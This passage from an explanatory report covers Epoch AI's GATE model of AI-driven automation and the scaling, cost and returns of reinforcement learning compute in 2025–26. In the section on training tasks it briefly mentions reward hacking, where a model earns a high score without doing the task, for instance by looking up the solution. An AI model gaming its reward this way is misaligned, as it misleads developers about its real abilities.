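| Largest training run at the start of 2025, FLOP | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Share of tasks automated at the start | 10% | 5% to 20% |
| Share of the remaining OOM over which automation rises | 55% | 40% to 80% |

The values of m and ι come from the 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson. The researchers chose 4 OOM for additional inference and added 1 OOM because a developer can also give up the savings from overtraining. The requirement for full automation is very uncertain. It comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra that drew on comparisons with the human brain and evolution.

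Between the 2025 starting point and full automation lie about 10.8 OOM. Automation rises over the last 55% of this distance, or 5.94 OOM, so it begins at about 10^30.56 effective FLOP. Above that point, the automated share of tasks is

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log₁₀(C × ι^(1/m)) − 30.56) / 5.94.

If C has reached 10³¹, AI could do about 17% of tasks without additional inference. With the default values, additional inference extends the model's reach by a factor of 10^(5/2), or about 316, to 10^33.5, which raises the automated share to about 55%.

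The additional tasks are expensive to run. For a task that would normally need a training run of size Cᵢ, the compute needed to match one human worker for a year is

max(1, Cᵢ/C)^m × 10^(15 + 9i) effective FLOP,

where i runs from 0 for the easiest task to 1 for the hardest. A task that calls for a training run of 10³³ would cost 100², or 10,000, times its minimum when C is 10³¹. If the training run grew tenfold, the cost would fall to 100 times the minimum. One OOM more training thus saves two OOM of inference, but only on tasks too hard for the current model.

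GATE has no separate variable for RL. The paper mentions RL from human feedback as one of several phases of continuous training, and a FLOP of RL counts the same as a FLOP of pre-training. The model can represent better training methods only as greater software efficiency, which initially grows by 70% a year. This makes o1's gain hard to represent. If reasoning training accounted for half of o1's estimated ninefold gain, measured in orders of magnitude, it was worth a factor of three. At GATE's initial rate, software progress would take about two years to produce that gain, but OpenAI achieved it within months.

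### Results

Epoch AI reported in its announcement of the model, also titled *GATE* (2025), that investment in compute could exceed 10% of world GDP, about 50 times its level at the time. Much of this spending would come before AI produced much value, because the planner expects large returns from automation later. Even with cautious assumptions about research, the world could build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. During automation, the economy would grow at 2 to 20 times its historical average of about 3% a year.

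Growth speeds up most towards the end because tasks in GATE complement each other, and those that only humans can do hold back total output. This follows from the default settings, under which people move freely to the remaining tasks. With the capital stock fixed and unlimited AI labour on a share f of tasks, output is multiplied by

(1 − f)^(−1.65).

Automating half of all tasks would roughly triple output, while automating 90% would multiply it by about 45.

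In its user guide to the model, Epoch AI calls these results "conditional forecasts", which depend on the chosen equations and parameter values, and warns that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns. The solution method can also fail for some settings, so the guide advises users to check surprising results by changing the parameters slightly. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025*, from January 2026, still describes GATE as a framework for exploring automation.

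### Objections

GATE's most easily checked result is plainly wrong. With the default settings, the planner immediately allocates 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI development. That is about 100 times the paper's figure for actual compute spending in 2024, $200 billion. Epoch AI called this unrealistic and attributed it to simplifications such as letting software replace people in every task, even those that would need a robot. The planner's perfect foresight also encourages early investment. Users can make investors uncertain about how far automation will go, or reduce the returns to research, but neither option is part of the basic version.

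GATE also leaves out data. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that this could make automation come too early in the model, particularly for tasks that involve physical experiments. By contrast, Barnett argued in a newsletter piece from the same period that most economically valuable tasks would resist automation for a long time because good data on how to do them are hard to collect. His example was video editing, where instructions for the software are easy to find but feedback on whether an edit is good is slow and expensive to get. On that view, more compute would not automate such tasks as smoothly as GATE assumes.

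Another problem is that GATE reduces all algorithmic progress to one number. It therefore treats improvements that reduce the compute needed for existing abilities the same as those that make new abilities possible. It also ignores the difference between calculations that chips can do in parallel and those that must happen in sequence. The paper cites a finding that delays in moving data could severely limit training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. GATE's default ceiling on software efficiency is 10,000 times the 2025 level. Even at that ceiling, and with the maximum help from inference, full automation would need about 10³⁰ physical FLOP of training, which is within that range and 2,000 times Grok 4's total.

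Epoch AI asked two outside reviewers for comments. One of them, the economist Ben Golub, called the model "an impressive achievement" and recommended publication. He particularly liked its distinction between better software, which improves every existing chip, and better hardware, which improves only new ones. His main criticism was that the model uses a single fixed number to describe how human and AI labour complement each other. An AI system that now helps an experienced worker might later supervise or replace that worker, and Golub thought such changes could alter the model's main predictions. The paper lists this as a limitation and cites the study he recommended, by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs.

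Golub also found the training–inference tradeoff unclear, asking why a larger model should need less inference when large models usually cost more per token. The equations only partly explain this. In them, a larger training run can lower the cost of a hard task but never raises the cost of an easy one, whereas in Ord's calculation a larger model makes every answer more expensive. Erdil and colleagues acknowledged that small models might sometimes do simple tasks more cheaply, but expected the effect on their results to be modest.

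Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought GATE was too conservative. He objected that its assumptions in effect ignore superhuman AI, which might do research faster or find new ways to make chips. He also noted that the model does not separate compute for research experiments from compute for training and inference, although he believed that experiments used the most. Epoch AI's later estimate of OpenAI's 2024 spending supports his belief about experiments.

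Greenblatt also asked whether including inference compute made any difference. It makes none at the start of a simulation, because a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP falls short of the point where automation begins to rise, even when additional inference multiplies its effective compute by 316. It matters a great deal later, because effective training compute must grow only about 230 times before new tasks can be automated, compared with about 72,000 times without additional inference. The paper treats five orders of magnitude as a decade of growth at recent rates. At that pace, inference brings the start of new automation forward by five years, though by less in simulations where the planner invests much faster.

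GATE also assumes that digital workers will find useful work. In October 2026, Jason Li and Lynette Bye wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that the compute under construction could support more AI agents than there are workers in the United States, and asked whether there would be work for the agents.

In late November 2026, Epoch AI's documentation still listed the 2025 paper's defaults for two core settings, the tradeoff and full automation, and Epoch AI was still planning a study of which parameters matter most. Simulations still began in 2025 with a largest training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of what xAI used for Grok 4 that year.

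## How far reinforcement learning can scale and what it returns, 2025–26

Epoch AI's projections to 2030 covered total training compute, but RL compute was growing much faster than the total. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and reported that it used ten times as much training compute. In May 2025, Josh You wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that he expected RL compute to catch up with the largest training runs, perhaps within a year, and then to grow no faster than they did.

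### When RL would catch up

The tenfold figure comes from an OpenAI chart that plots AIME scores against training compute. Josh You inferred that the chart covers only reasoning training, because an early version of o1 scored about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would be unlikely if that were all the compute used to train it. The chart did not show absolute amounts of compute, so he turned to models whose developers had disclosed more.

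| Model | RL stage, FLOP | Compared with pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6 × 10²³ | about 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | about 10²³ | under 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 10²⁰ | under 0.01% |

Ege Erdil estimated that R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, generated about 2 trillion tokens during RL, at a cost of roughly $1 million. R1's benchmark scores were very similar to o1's, so its compute is a reasonable guide to o1's. The other two models are less informative because Nvidia and Microsoft had first trained them on examples of reasoning, many of them written by other reasoning models.

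Suppose that RL compute starts at 6 × 10²³ FLOP and grows tenfold every four months, while the largest training runs start at 10²⁶ FLOP and grow fourfold a year. The two are equal after t months if

6 × 10²³ × 10^(t/4) = 10²⁶ × 4^(t/12).

The initial gap is 2.22 orders of magnitude (OOM), and it closes by 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20 OOM a month, so RL catches up in about 11 months. This assumes that RL compute grows tenfold every four months. If tenfold growth takes three months, RL catches up in about 8 months, and if it takes five, in about 15. If o3 had already used ten times as much RL compute as R1, the gap would close in about six months.

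After that, RL compute could grow only about 4× a year, compared with 1,000× before. OpenAI's charts suggested that scores in mathematics and programming rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in RL compute. If so, growth in RL compute would provide three such gains a year before convergence and only 0.6 a year afterwards. Josh You thought progress in reasoning models might slow, unless most of it had come from better data and algorithms.

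He also saw reasons why RL might stall earlier. Developers could run out of suitable problems, or find that the experiments needed to choose problems and scoring methods cost far more than the final run. It was unclear how far the gains would extend beyond mathematics and programming.

### What developers have disclosed since

In July 2025, sooner than this calculation implies, xAI presented a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used as much compute for RL as for pre-training. If so, RL took half of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for the whole run, or about 400 times Erdil's figure for R1. Other companies probably used a smaller share of their compute for RL. A month earlier, SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, had reported that AI companies generally spent little on RL compared with pre-training.

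Erdil's figure may also have been too high. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) cites DeepSeek's later disclosure that RL for R1-Zero, a sister model of R1, took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the pre-training compute. From that starting share, convergence would take about 15 months instead of 11.

RL's share of training compute depends on whether it is measured in chip time or FLOP. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips reach 5% to 20% of their peak speed during RL and 15% to 35% during pre-training. A developer that splits chip time equally between RL and pre-training would therefore perform about half as many FLOP in RL as in pre-training.

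By 2026, RL had overtaken pre-training in compute in at least one smaller project. Cursor, which makes programming software, trained its model Composer 1.5 with 20 times as much RL as its predecessor, starting from the same pre-trained model. According to Digital Applied, post-training used more compute than had been used to pre-train the base model. Cursor also announced that it would train a later, much larger model from scratch with ten times as much total compute.

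Growth in RL compute at xAI must have slowed. Tenfold growth every four months would have taken it from 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025 to 2.5 × 10²⁹ a year later, almost 30 times what the whole of Colossus 2 could perform in three months. No public figures show when RL caught up at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or how fast it has grown there since. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis reported that AI companies were still concentrating on increasing RL compute and gaining a lot from it. Compute budgets, which must eventually limit this growth, are rising more slowly. Josh You estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

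### Training tasks as a constraint

The supply of problems did become a bottleneck. In early 2026, Barber and Denain described the market for them in Epoch AI's newsletter after interviewing 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers. A model trains in an "environment", such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, which determines what actions the model can take and what those actions do. Each task has an instruction and a grader, usually automatic, that scores the result.

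A task typically cost $200 to $2,000. One supplier, Mechanize, estimated that developers spent about $2,400 of compute on each task during RL, so a faulty task can waste more in compute than its low price saves. At that rate, $10 billion of RL compute would require over four million tasks. Managing the people who write the tasks and checking their work was a bigger obstacle for suppliers than money. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, while OpenAI expected to spend about $19 billion on R&D compute in 2026.

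The interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by looking up the solution. Tasks also have to be the right difficulty for the model, because if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the results don't show which approaches work better. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%. At 2%, a batch of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of containing at least one success. As the model improves, developers need harder tasks, which often take longer to attempt.

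### What the first reasoning models gained

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, who estimated o1's ninefold gain on GPQA Diamond in August 2025, began by fitting an S-shaped curve, f, that relates pre-training compute to benchmark scores for one developer's models. Reading the curve backwards gives the pre-training compute that would have produced the reasoning model's score. If C is the training compute of the model without reasoning training, then

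compute-equivalent gain = f⁻¹(score of the reasoning model) / C.

They compared GPT-4o with o1-preview, o1 at medium and high settings, and o3 at its high setting. They also compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. On GPQA Diamond and two sets of mathematics problems, the gains centred on about 10×. Some of the pairings are guesses, since OpenAI may, for instance, have built o3 on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o.

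The gain was close to zero on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken, and on a test of creative writing. About 10% of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs showed essentially no improvement, while most showed an improvement of more than 5 percentage points. Ho and Berg suspected that reasoning helps less where answers are hard to check or depend on images. They were not confident in this explanation, because reasoning models did better on another visual test. They also warned that benchmarks tend to consist of tasks with checkable answers, which may make the gains look more general than they are.

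The method cannot cleanly separate the effects of reasoning training and longer thinking. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so the half of the gain that Ho and Berg attributed to reasoning training includes some effect of extra inference. They also ignored improvements in pre-training methods, so they may have underestimated the total gain.

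### Ord's estimate of the returns

Toby Ord examined the same Claude models and concluded that most of their gain came from longer thinking. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), he used OpenAI's charts to estimate what further RL would add. When it announced o1, OpenAI had published two graphs of AIME scores, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute per answer. Each covers about two OOM. Over that range, more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, but more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The gains per OOM are

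inference: (80 − 20) / 2 = 30 points

RL: (66 − 33) / 2 = 16.5 points.

Ord treated the second slope as half the first, so RL must scale by twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain. Going from 20% to 80% would take 100× more inference or 10,000× more RL. Calculating from the rounded scores gives about 4,000× for RL. In OpenAI's chart for o3, the score rose from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of RL, which supports a figure of this size. Ord also found that o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same performance, as his rule predicts for ten times as much RL. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, but OpenAI has not disclosed how much RL it used for GPT-5, so this comparison cannot test the rule.

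Ord calculated that if RL uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, ten times more RL raises total training compute by only about 9%, from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training amount. If the two are equal, ten times more RL raises the total 5.5-fold. He estimated that matching the improvement from one GPT generation to the next, which had taken about 100× more pre-training, would take a million times more RL. He expected that RL could be scaled up once or twice more beyond GPT-5 without adding much to total training compute. After that, he expected most gains to come from longer thinking, which increases the compute needed for every answer.

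In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord offers a theoretical reason for the poor returns. For most of a pre-training run, each token gives the model about 3 bits of information to learn from. In RL, a model may generate 10,000 tokens, or a million on long tasks, before it learns whether it succeeded, and that result provides at most one bit. But these figures are upper limits on what a model can learn, and one bit about success may be more useful than many bits about the wording of a web comment. Ord's best guess was that RL produces deep skill in the areas developers train on, with less spillover to other areas.

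### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a newsletter piece from February, accepts much of this. When a model can already solve a task with enough inference, adding inference often seems more efficient than adding RL. RL also makes new tasks possible, but largely by letting the model make good use of longer outputs.

According to the reply, the evidence for the 10,000× figure is thin because OpenAI's graphs have few points and the original version had no numbers on the compute axes. Ord had already addressed part of this objection in his revised paper of November 2025, which reproduces a labelled version confirming that both compute axes span a factor of 100. The evidence still comes from one benchmark and one developer's early models.

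Better algorithms could also make RL more productive. The reply cites a comparison by Khatri and colleagues in which their method, ScaleRL, improved more than twice as fast with each tenfold increase in compute as GRPO, the method DeepSeek used. In Ord's calculation, doubling the rate of improvement would cut the increase in RL compute needed to match 100× more inference from 10,000× to 100×. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, a 100× increase in RL would still raise total training compute about 50-fold.

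The experiments behind the comparison were far smaller than o3's training. Khatri and colleagues described the success rate R after RL compute C with the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

where R₀ is the initial success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which half the possible gain has arrived, and B sets the steepness. They fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters, and it predicted the second half well. Methods differed in their ceilings as well as their efficiency. In one test, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of its RL compute, so the return on RL also depends on the model that enters it.

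A ceiling means that more RL eventually stops improving a given model on a given set of tasks, but short runs give little indication of where that happens. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a straight line on a logarithmic axis fits RL results about as well as the S-shaped curve. Both predicted results in mathematics reliably up to about twice the compute used for the fit, but their predictions were worse in programming and planning. Ord's projection to a millionfold increase goes far beyond that range.

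### Falling prices

The reply's other main objection was that the cost of a given capability falls quickly. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took o4-mini 43 million output tokens in April 2025, but GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. The reply estimated the general trend very roughly at 5–10× a year. It warned that the decline could slow because very small models may never become capable agents. It also warned that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models trained to imitate larger ones.

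Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate an even faster fall in price, 13× a year. Their article summarizes Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), which tracks the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Prices fell 7–10× a year on the games and 16–19× in mathematics. In the most striking case, the price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. The article calls the 30-cent model o3, but the release date it gives, 31 January 2025, is that of o3-mini.

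The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 75× a year, and the decline slows to 4.7× a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition lowers the price. Some of the early fall may therefore reflect shrinking profit margins rather than cheaper computation.

These findings contradict the idea that any particular capability stays expensive to run. If prices fall 13× a year, they would offset a hundredfold increase in tokens in less than two years. Ord is still right that the newest capabilities can be expensive when they appear, and each new advance may bring high costs again. His argument that RL can no longer be scaled cheaply once it matches pre-training also holds, since it uses the same arithmetic as Josh You's. The ratio of 10,000 to 100 is still a rough description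 of o1 and o3 on one mathematics exam.

### The acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index

If RL was a new source of progress, overall measures of capability should have risen faster after 2024. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks on one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI initially estimated that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, going from about 8 points a year to about 15. OpenAI released o1-preview five months later, and Epoch AI said only that the change "roughly coincides" with reasoning models and a greater focus on RL.

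Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checking how well each curve predicted later results. Three measures had accelerated: the index, a set of mathematics benchmarks, and METR's estimates of how long a task AI agents can complete. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described these three measures best overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI later estimated that the best models had improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

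Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models but not to RL alone. Within the same few months, developers increased RL, allowed more inference and trained models to write out their reasoning, so the data don't show how much each change contributed. The three measures that showed acceleration concentrate on mathematics and programming, where RL works best. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems with only five attempts at each, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

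Through mid-2026, the index showed no sign of the slowdown that Josh You had thought possible. The best score rose 13.4 points from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, a rate of 14.8 points a year. It rose another 12.5 points by the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a rate of 14.9 points a year. Either RL compute at the leading companies kept growing quickly for longer than he expected, or better methods, better tasks and more inference made up for its slower growth.
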